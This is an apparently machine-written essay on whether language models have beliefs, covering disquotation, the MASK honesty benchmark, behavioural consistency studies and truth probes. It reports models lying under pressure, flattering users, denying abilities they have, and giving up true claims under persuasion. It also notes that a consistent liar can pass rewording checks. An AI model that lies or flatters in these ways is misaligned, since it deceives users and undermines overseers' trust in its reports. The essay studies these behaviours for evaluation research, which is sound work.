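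The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Someone who asserts Moore's sentence presents themselves as believing that it is raining in the first half, then denies believing it in the second. There is no conflict if they are only reading the sentence from a worksheet, because reading aloud does not commit anyone to a belief.

Not everyone accepts that honest assertion requires belief. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and has crossed safely many times, but still steps back and expects the glass to give way. She is allowed to say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is" if people should assert only what they have good grounds for, but not if they should assert only what they believe. Under the good-grounds rule, a person can assert something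 in good faith without believing it, so an honest assertion is not enough to show belief.

### Whether models meet the conditions

Large models use the words for ordinary facts, such as "capital" and "France", much as everyone else does, but it is less clear that they are competent with the word "believe" when they apply it to themselves. Kripke imagined someone so confused that he takes a man's rejection of "Doctors are happy" as a sign that the man believes it. If this person then says "Many believe that doctors are happy", we should not take him at his word, because he does not know what "belief" means. Developers often train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model could learn those phrases without connecting them to anything that its other answers depend on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a similar case,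 in which models that have learned to refuse certain requests sometimes deny having abilities that they plainly show elsewhere.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is roughly like reflection. This tends to improve the answer, as it did when GPT-5 recalled facts in reverse. But Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects to Evans's method because considering whether p may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. If a tester asks a model whether it believes that 391 is prime, the model may work out that 391 is 17 times 23 and answer "no". The answer is good evidence of what the model concluded, but poor evidence of what it believed before it was asked.

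Sincerity is the hardest condition to apply. If "sincere" just means "saying what one believes", the disquotation principle is true by definition and useless as a test, because the tester would already have to know what the model believes. A useful test needs a sign of sincerity that the tester can check without knowing this.

One reason for doubt is that chatbots tend to flatter users and validate whatever they say, because developers adjust models according to people's ratings and people like to hear that they are right. A "yes" that comes from this tendency is like Mary's polite nod. Smith and colleagues think that testers can readily measure the tendency from behaviour. One way, though the example is not theirs, is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint of what the user thinks. If the answer follows the hint, it is weak evidence of what the model believes.

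Role-play is harder to screen out. An actor who says "I killed the king" is not insincere the way a liar is, but the line shows nothing about what the actor believes. Models readily take on roles, often when the user has described a situation without asking for role-play.

Some philosophers doubt that a model's internal states are the kind that a sincere answer could express. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one is not. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states succeed when its predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true. On this argument, such a model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. But developers usually train models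 further, using human ratings that reward true answers among other things. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give the internal states truth as a goal and so make them beliefs, though they acknowledge the worry that raters reward what they take to be true rather than what is true.

For models that do have beliefs, they propose a graded version of disquotation. Before each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After the question "Is it the case that p?", let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in p, meaning how strongly it believes p, is then

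cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent, and the remaining 0.2 to replies that avoid the question, such as "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature." Its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Dividing by the sum of assent and dissent excludes the evasive replies, so reticence does not lower the credence. This does not correct for insincerity, and Hofweber and colleagues say the method will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

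### "As an AI, I have no beliefs"

The formula uses the bare question, and there is a practical reason to prefer it. A model may tell a user that Paris is the capital of France and then, when asked whether it believes this, reply that as an AI it has no beliefs. A model with no beliefs does not believe that Paris is the capital of France, so the two statements together amount to "Paris is the capital of France, but I do not believe that it is", which has Moore's omissive form.

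If both statements are sincere, reflective and competent, the principles lead to a contradiction:

1. The model asserts that Paris is the capital, so it believes this.
2. If step 3 of the earlier argument applies to it, it also believes that it believes this.
3. It denies "I believe that Paris is the capital", so, by the converse principle, it does not believe that it believes this.

One could avoid the problem by giving up the idea that a model with beliefs can tell what it believes, or by saying that the model, like the woman on the skywalk, asserted the fact about Paris on good grounds without believing it. If neither is right and the statement about Paris was sincere, then either the converse principle is false or the denial does not meet the principle's conditions.

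The converse might fail for the reason Salmon gave. A model that rejects "I believe that Paris is the capital" may accept "I'm confident that Paris is the capital", in which case it is rejecting only the wording. More often, the problem is probably the denial itself. A model trained to disclaim beliefs will do so for every claim, whether about Paris or green cheese, so its denials are no evidence about which claims it believes.

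The denial also undermines itself. If the model sincerely accepts "I have no beliefs", the disquotation principle implies that it believes it has none. That is itself a belief, so the denial is false. The denial can be true only if the principle doesn't apply to the model. Its statement about Paris would then be like an entry in a railway timetable. A timetable that ended with "This timetable has no beliefs" would be odd but not absurd, because a timetable doesn't assert anything. So the denial may well be true, but nobody can establish that by relying on the model's own statement.

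Models do detect something wrong with Moore's sentence when a person says it. Zheng and colleagues took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a character called Robin sincerely say each with one of three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They asked 12 models whether what Robin said made sense. The models ranked the three as people do, with Moore's sentence between the ordinary one and the contradiction, except for Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering. When Robin was only reading the claim from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

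The models do not seem to have reached these judgements by thinking about what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues also described 12 situations she might be in and asked how likely she was to say each sentence. Most of the models predicted that she would assert only what she believed, even against her evidence. Zheng and colleagues then told the models that she had said Moore's sentence and asked which situation she was in. With reasoning, the models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent, depending on the model family, of the situations in which, by their own ratings, she would never have said it. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They did not test what models say about themselves, but a model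 that knows the rule only in this way could easily break it when talking about its own beliefs.

### When "I believe" is not about belief

In 1952 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson pointed out that verbs like "believe" often work as asides. Someone who says "The library, I believe, closes at six" is talking about the library, and adds "I believe" to warn the listener not to rely too heavily on the claim. If the library closes at five, the speaker was wrong, even if they did believe it closed at six.

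A model's "I believe" may be a hedge of this kind, learned from millions of people who used it that way. If so, "I believe that p" is a cautious assertion of p, and it is about as much evidence that the model believes p as a plain assertion would be. It does not show that the model has any view about its own mind. So a model that writes "I believe the library closes at six" and later says that it has no beliefs has not necessarily changed its mind. Hofweber and colleagues treat "I am quite sure that p" similarly, as "p, and I am quite sure of it". They count only the first part as assent, so that they can still ask whether the model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

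Questions can work this way too. *The Puzzle of Transparency* mentions philosophers inclined to think that someone who asks "Do you think there's going to be a third world war?" isn't really asking about the other person's state of mind. If a model treats "Do you believe that p?" as a polite way of asking whether p is true, it will answer about the world, but it may produce its standard disclaimer if it takes the words literally.

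Answers of "no" raise a further problem, because people often say "I don't believe that p" to mean "I believe that not-p". When Zheng and colleagues reworded Moore's sentence as "p, but I don't think it is", Gemma 31B and Haiku, without reasoning, accepted it more often than the original, perhaps because they treated "I don't think it is" as "I think it isn't". Kripke suggested giving speakers a separate sign for lack of belief, and a tester can do the same by offering "I believe it is false" and "I have no view" as different answers.

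With those precautions, researchers could learn something by asking models both "Is it true that p?" and "Do you believe that p?" about the same claims. A sincere, competent speaker who knows her own mind says "yes" to both or to neither, so a model whose answers differed would fail at least one of these conditions. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

The closest evidence concerns the user's beliefs rather than the model's. In Nguyen and Salim (2026), *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, a user states a belief and asks "Do I believe that X?", to which the right answer is always "yes". One model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answered 85.3 per cent of direct questions about X correctly but only 63.2 per cent of the questions about the user's belief. Accuracy also depended on how the user expressed the belief. Averaged over ten models, it was 28 percentage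 points higher for true claims than for false ones when the user said "I believe", 49 points higher with "I am certain", and 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". If models are as sensitive to wording when the question is about themselves, a comparison would need to test other wordings besides "believe".

### MASK: comparing answers with and without pressure

To test whether models lie, researchers have to decide what the models believe, and the best-known test relies on something very close to disquotation. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intention that someone else accept it as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to factual questions when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. The mark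 of sincerity is thus the absence of pressure, which a tester can check without already knowing what the model believes.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent). The procedure has several steps:

1. A pressure prompt, written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press release.
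2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to.
4. If the neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, the model counts as having no belief. If it avoids the issue under pressure, it counts as evasive. If it commits itself under pressure to something other than its neutral answer, it counts as lying.

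A model that wrongly thinks the poverty rate was 15 per cent, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Earlier benchmarks often failed to separate accuracy from honesty, so models that had only learned more facts scored as more honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly) but less honest (−0.60). Far stronger models have come out since, and the 2025 scores do not show how often those models lie.

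The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every awkward question would score perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, or shown no settled belief, in at least 27 per cent of the examples, since it was openly honest in at most 46 per cent. Scoring this way is reasonable in a test for lying, but a high score does not mean that the model's answers generally reveal its beliefs.

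Ren and colleagues checked their method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdict agreed with theirs in 86.4 per cent. They also went back to GPT-4o after its replies under pressure, tried to remove the pressure, and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases where the benchmark had found it either honest or lying. These results give the method some support, but the second check is less independent than it looks because it also relies on the assumption that a model is sincere once nobody is pushing it.

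Simple remedies helped a little. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised honesty scores by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and by 8.8 points for the larger Llama-2-13B.

### When the context changes the belief

The comparison in MASK shows a lie only if the model believes the same thing in both conversations. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that its beliefs may differ between the two. A person who says one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday may have lied, but may instead have changed their mind, and a few lines of text can apparently change what a model believes.

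Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's own model, that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Judged by its answers elsewhere, Gemini was saying something false whenever it then called itself Qwen, but it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did giving it a much less plausible character. The researchers conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, Gemini was sincere both when it called itself Qwen and when it answered differently elsewhere, and a test that compared those answers would have counted an honest mistake as a lie.

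MASK's own prompts may have the opposite problem of inviting the model to perform. In one of them, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether everything is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply began with the agent snapping to attention, "my posture ramrod straight", a detail people do not usually include when they lie. The agent then assured the President that all was well. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always stepped out of the role. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

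That example comes from a group in which the prompt itself supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this is why MASK asks no neutral questions for the group. MASK therefore collects no sincere answer in these cases. It assumes that the model believes what the prompt says about the breach, although a model that takes the scene for fiction presumably doesn't believe that there are any documents.

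Ren and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They left out prompts that claimed new evidence for a falsehood, since those might change the model's belief, and they avoided obvious fiction and placeholder names such as "John Doe". Smith and colleagues' results suggest that this was not enough, at least for newer models. But the results do not undermine every example in the benchmark. If a model gives the right poverty rate when asked neutrally, gives a false one in a press release, and afterwards acknowledges that the figure was false, its belief has not obviously changed.

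The neutral question has a context too, either an instruction or a default role, and a model may have been trained to answer it in a particular way. The tester can safely report that the model consistently answers "yes" when asked in a particular setting. The further claim that the model believes p, and still believes it in other settings, depends on how stable its answers are.

A tester can usually check this by asking the model more questions in the new setting, worded in several ways. Smith and colleagues accept that this is often enough. It fails in the case that matters most for safety, because a model that is keeping up a lie and a model that has sincerely changed its mind will both give the same false answer to every rewording.

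## The view that only a pattern of answers and choices shows belief

The woman on the glass skywalk has good grounds for saying it is safe, but she steps back anyway. Anyone watching would judge what she believes partly from that step and partly from her other actions, such as whether she lets her child run across. Actions can also expose a liar who gives the same false answer to every question. Some philosophers conclude that a single answer, even a sincere one, shows little about belief unless it fits with many other answers and choices.

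### Interpretationism

The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett went further and held that to have a belief is to fit such a pattern, a view called interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

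The definition mentions desires because beliefs alone predict no actions. Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. The same action can come from different combinations of belief and desire. Mary may nod because she believes that the moon is made of green cheese and wants to be truthful, or she may not believe this and nod because she wants to be polite. Her other choices can show which explanation is right. If she is only being polite, she will also nod when the next friend says that the moon is made of rock.

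According to interpretationism, a belief report is made true by the whole pattern of actual and possible behaviour, with no further fact behind it. Under the disquotation principle, by contrast, a sincere answer is a sign of a belief. Someone who rejects interpretationism can still treat the pattern as evidence of belief, and perhaps as better evidence than any one answer.

Much depends on what counts as predicting "well enough". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, require an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires to be simpler than its rivals and to predict accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more, so by this standard the apple has no such desire. A person who buys a coffee does have desires,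 because the rival explanation would be a description of their cells, which is vastly more complicated and hardly more accurate. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing in 1979 to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, though he thought doing so was more useful for machines whose workings are hard to see.

Lederman and Mahowald base their own case that language models have beliefs on a guessing game. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description plainly fits Robespierre, and the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for him. That explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions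 about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being right should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that researchers still need to establish how reliably models can use invented names in this way.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested the idea on a larger scale, without taking a side on whether interpretationism is true. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

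- Medicine: real patient records from a US health survey, where the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- A social game: transcripts of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them. The unknown is whether a particular player is one.
- Science: descriptions of survey experiments, where the unknown is which of two groups of participants gave the higher average answer.

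For each case they put 16 questions to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated conditions, which came in three forms. The model had to act if the probability reached a given threshold, or to weigh a missed case against a false alarm, or to accept or decline a bet. Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that the three forms matched:

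| Act if the probability is at least | A missed case costs, compared with a false alarm | Points won if the event occurs (one point lost if it does not) |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times as much | 2 |
| 20% | 4 times as much | 4 |
| 10% | 9 times as much | 9 |
| 5% | 19 times as much | 19 |

The bet in the top row offers odds of 2 to 1. If the model gives the event a probability p, its expected gain from accepting is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is positive when p is above one third. A model that puts the probability at 60 per cent would therefore gain 0.8 points on average. If its goal is to maximise its average points, declining the bet is inconsistent with its answer. But a risk-averse model might have a reason to decline, so one refusal isn't enough to establish what a model believes.

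### One number behind the answers

Smolin and Wilder supposed that for each case the model has a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, and that each of its 16 answers reflects z with some noise. This is a latent belief: nobody reads it from one answer, and an observer infers it from many. With enough decimal places, one number could encode any 16 answers at all, so the supposition has content only if it limits how z relates to what the model does. For a yes-or-no decision they used

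logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z).

Here a = 1 means that the model acts, for instance by accepting the bet, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that it acts given z. The logit of a probability z is its log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)), which is 0 at even odds. The log-odds that the model acts rise linearly with the log-odds of its belief. The slope β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Together, α and β set the tipping point, the z at which the model acts half the time.

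For the bet at 2 to 1, the tipping point should be one third. A model with that tipping point and a z of 0.6 accepts the bet three times in four if β is 1, and more than 99 times in 100 if β is 5. A higher β therefore means that the model's choices follow its belief more closely.

The test of the whole idea was whether z could predict answers that had played no part in estimating it:

1. Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases and used the rest to estimate α and β for each decision, along with similar settings for the other questions.
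2. For each case they had set aside, they estimated z from the three answers about probability.
3. From z they predicted the 13 decisions, and compared the predictions with what the model had decided.
4. They then went the other way, estimating z from the decisions and predicting the three answers about probability.

They scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases that the model had treated differently and checking whether the prediction ordered them correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of these comparisons for the most capable models, and much less often for weak ones. The weakest models' choices did follow z, but only slightly and with a lot of noise.

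Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three forms of decision and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three domains. The strongest models stayed predictable in both tests, which is much closer to what interpretationists ask for than success on familiar questions. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one brought no noticeable improvement.

These scores compare a model's answers with one another, not with the truth. A model that is wrong about every patient could score perfectly if its decisions fitted its mistaken estimates. The method therefore does not infer belief from accuracy, an inference that is invalid under the logic of belief reports.

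Smolin and Wilder also checked how much an observer loses by asking only one question. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance that they got from all the other answers together. If the other answers together ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly, for example, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86 per cent correctly. This suggests that asking a strong model directly loses little compared with running 16 prompts. But the researchers asked only for the probability that the patient has the disease, and none of the 16 prompts contained the word "believe", so the result does not show how well a model would answer "Do you believe that this patient has kidney disease?"

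The weaker models often broke the rules in the prompts. Many of them needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Suppose that a model accepts 2 to 1 bets only when z is above 0.7. If it states 60 per cent, it will decline the bet, which is inconsistent with maximising its points, but an observer who knows its threshold can predict the refusal. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even less capable models may have something like degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plotted, the differences between the forms had largely disappeared.

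Twelve of the 13 decisions have thresholds of one third or below. A model that follows the instructions and is 60 per cent sure should give the same 12 answers as one that is 95 per cent sure, so these decisions are of little use for measuring differences between strong beliefs.

A harder problem is that a much simpler system could pass the medical part of the test. A hospital calculator could work out a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and recommend screening above whatever threshold the doctor enters. That threshold would be enough to predict all its recommendations. An interpretationist can accept, with McCarthy, that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief, or can reply that its formula explains everything it does at least as simply as belief would. The calculator cannot play Werewolf, however, and nobody has a comparably simple formula for what a large model does across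 all three domains, so an interpretationist sees some value in ascribing beliefs to the model. Those who think that belief requires a particular kind of internal state will not accept this argument.

### Models that say one thing and do another

Researchers have often checked whether models' stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that this work rarely tests whether models use their confidence to choose actions when the payoffs change. Several studies that did compare what models say with what they do found that the two differed.

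Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. In every version of the experiment, each model's bets matched the side its own confidence favoured in at most 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the opposite side.

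Almost all the models had bet on the correct side in a warm-up with a fair coin, so most of them could tell which side of a bet was good value. If they had then moved their estimates towards the market's odds, that would explain a smaller bet, or none, more easily than a bet on the opposite side. Suppose a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the market gives it 30. If the model moves part of the way towards the market, to 50 per cent, say, "yes" is still the better bet.

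In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked trivia questions and let models use a search tool when they were unsure. Models searched somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some the connection was close to zero. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. The models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in. Models whose confidence matched their accuracy were hardly more consistent than the others, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments.

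Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are partly right. The methods of measuring confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence that guides its decisions. The first is a reason to doubt that a single answer shows what a model believes, but only the second is a reason to doubt that models have beliefs.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that assumes very little about a model's preferences. They gave four model settings 200 cases in each of four medical tasks, with five repetitions. In one conversation the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in a separate one it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

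Their main test checks whether a model's choices reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If the 30 per cent reflected all the model's information, the condition would be equally common in both groups. If the condition is more common in the diagnosed group, the model's diagnoses drew on information that the 30 per cent left out.

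In all 16 combinations of model and task, knowing the model's choice as well as its stated probability improved predictions of the patient's true condition. It reduced the prediction error by 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Some of this could be due to harmless rounding, if a model says "30 per cent" for everything from 27 to 33. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices moved steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, and went the wrong way in only one. A model that passed both tests might still not be truthful, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could do the same.

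A model's choices can also fail to match the reasons it gives for them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between two options, such as two drugs, and name the attribute that had mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, for instance efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni fitted a simple formula to each model's choices in 400 problems, and it correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices in 100 new ones. But the model named the attribute that the formula weighted most heavily only 61 per cent of the time.

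The second figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Freedman and Toni took the deciding attribute to be the one that best supported the formula's predicted choice. In nearly a fifth of cases, the formula predicted the wrong choice, so that attribute supported the option the model had turned down. A model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice would then count as mistaken. If all the matches came from cases where the formula was right, the models named the same attribute as the formula in about three quarters of those cases. The remaining mismatches concern how much a model cares about safety or efficacy, which is closer to a desire than to a belief about the drugs.

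Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how long a belief lasts under pressure. They picked five claims that people rarely give up, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and argued against each for 20 turns. They used appeals to friendship, doubts about whether a model can know anything, and the model's own earlier concessions, but offered no evidence against the claims. They ran each dialogue five times with eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Every model gave way in at least one dialogue, either by accepting the falsehood or by declining to judge. The newer models mostly resisted the appeals to friendship and held out longer, but eventually yielded to arguments that their confidence was only statistics from their training text.

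Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in one run out of five, so their results show that such conversations happen, but not how often. They also recorded only what the models said. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described a world where ships fade into the haze without dipping below the horizon. It may have come to believe this, or it may have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that the model marked as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that they could not detect unmarked pretence. An interpretationist would also want to see choices, such as whether the model would still plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney across the Pacific.

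### How much of the disagreement comes from the models and tasks

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Freedman and Toni studied reasons, and Sokol and colleagues studied resistance to pressure, so neither result conflicts with the finding that a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues, who included Wilder, found real but small gaps for the strongest models, but they tested only one stated number. When Smolin and Wilder instead inferred z from all 16 answers, capable models' decisions added very little information about the truth beyond z.

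The conflict with Pal and colleagues is sharper. Differences in age and ability may explain part of it, since their models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are considerably older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were also inconsistent. These differences cannot explain all of it, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

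Reasoning before answering accounts for some of the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases, asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case, and separately asked for decisions at nine thresholds. They then separated the losses caused by wrong estimates from those caused by decisions that didn't follow the estimates. Suppose the true probability is 50 per cent and the model should act above 30 per cent, but does not. If it had stated 20 per cent, its estimate was to blame, but if it had stated 50 per cent, it failed to act on its own estimate.

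With three features in the table, GPT-5.5 lost almost the same amount through bad estimates when it reasoned first (0.005) as when it did not (0.007), on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss. Failing to act on its estimates caused no loss with reasoning and a loss of 0.022 without. A consistent decision-maker should also act at every threshold up to its degree of belief and at none above it. GPT-5.5 did this in every case when it reasoned and in 82 to 90 per cent when it did not. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in fewer than half of the cases with three or more features.

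Such failures may occur because the model has a belief but cannot work out what to do about it. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose correctly with reasoning, but 10 to 13 per cent of its choices were still wrong without it, even though the model no longer had to form a belief about the case. At least some inconsistency is therefore a failure of calculation. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, which probably helped their models but did not make the weak ones consistent.

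The task matters too, even for recent models. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models to say which way a market would move when nobody could have known. Given only the question, they committed to a direction in 6.5 per cent of cases. As Aggarwal added more professional-looking market data, this rose to 54 per cent, while the models' stated probabilities hardly changed. Invented data had about the same effect as real data. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also reports that, in a variant of chess with hidden information, models' moves can be inconsistent with the beliefs they state.

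An interpretationist could say that the market data changed the desires of Aggarwal's models but not their beliefs. A user who supplies a screen of figures presumably wants a forecast, and the model may have wanted to provide one. This reply is plausible, but it threatens interpretationism. If interpreters may suppose a new desire for each new prompt, they can make any behaviour fit any belief, and ascribing a belief then predicts nothing.

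Yamin and colleagues let a model prefer any action given any outcome, but did not let its preferences depend on how the case was described. By that standard, Aggarwal's models did not act on a stable combination of belief and desire. Together, these results suggest that the latest models come close to acting on one when the prompt states the payoffs and gives them time to reason, and that their behaviour is less predictable when they must guess what the user wants.

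### A bet has a wording too

Predicting choices from one belief does not show that the believer also accepts what follows from it. Yamin and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that models stated were consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients are over 60, and the risk is 40 per cent for them and 20 per cent for the rest, the risk for a patient of unknown age must be 30 per cent. The models' probabilities often broke this rule, and the models that acted most consistently on their probabilities were not necessarily the ones that followed it. Interpretationists usually assume that the believer is rational, but a model can apparently be rational enough for an observer to predict its choices and still miss consequences of what it believes.

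Names cause a similar difficulty, and using bets does not avoid substitution failure. A bet on whether Superman can fly pays out in exactly the same circumstances as a bet on whether Clark Kent can, but each bet has to be offered in words. Lois would happily pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Superman can fly, and another 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Clark Kent cannot. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is certain to lose 80 cents, even though she has made no mistake in reasoning. To predict what she will buy, an observer has to know which name is on the ticket.

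Smolin and Wilder's prompts could not have detected this in a model, because they vary the decision but not the names. In their published Werewolf example, the model has to judge whether a player is a werewolf, and every prompt calls that player "Jamie". The z they infer is therefore a degree of belief in the claim under that name. They could easily extend the test by using "the player who speaks last" in half of the prompts, since Jamie speaks last. If one z still predicted all the answers, the change of wording would have made no difference. If a separate z for each wording improved the predictions, the model would be in something like Lois's position.

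Even then, the pattern would not settle how to describe the model's beliefs. Suppose the transcript gave Jamie a second name and the model bet differently depending on which name was used. The accounts of Frege, Salmon, and Crimmins and Perry would differ on what the model believes, as they do in the case of Twain and Clemens, but all would fit its bets. An interpretationist would need some other reason, such as simplicity, to choose between them, or would have to accept that nothing makes one of them right and the others wrong.

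## The view that belief must be found in the model's internal states

Some philosophers think that belief depends on internal states rather than on behavior, such as a model's answers and bets. On their view, often called representationalism, Mary believes that p if she has an internal state that represents p and plays the right part in producing what she says and does. Her nods and bets are evidence of that state, but the state itself makes the report "Mary believes that p" true.

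Looking inside the model is also useful in practice because rewording a question may not expose a model that lies consistently. If a model has an internal state that tracks what it takes to be true and guides its behaviour, that state should differ between a lie and a sincere change of mind.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can read every number in a model's calculations, change any of them to see what happens to the output, and restart the model with no memory of earlier attempts. But researchers cannot pay a model for a good forecast, so its bets may mean less than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to show much, since the models of the time made no long-term plans. That argument is weaker now that models work on long tasks as agents, and Smolin and Wilder have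 since found considerable order in their choices.

One objection is that a model trained to predict text does not need to track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution favoured humans for leaving more descendants rather than for being right, yet people are right about many things. The reply shows that a text predictor could contain a state that tracks the truth. It does not resolve Hofweber and colleagues' worry that such a state is a belief only if truth is its goal.

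### How researchers train a truth probe

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, its activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. Later words take in information from earlier ones. By the last word of "The earth is round", the activations can therefore contain information about the whole sentence, and researchers usually read them there. To train a truth probe, they:

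1. write many statements and label each one true or false;
2. run each statement through the model and record the activations at the last word in one layer;
3. give the probe these numbers, without the statement, and have it output a number between 0 and 1;
4. adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones;
5. test it on statements about subjects that were not in its training.

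The simplest probe has the form

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

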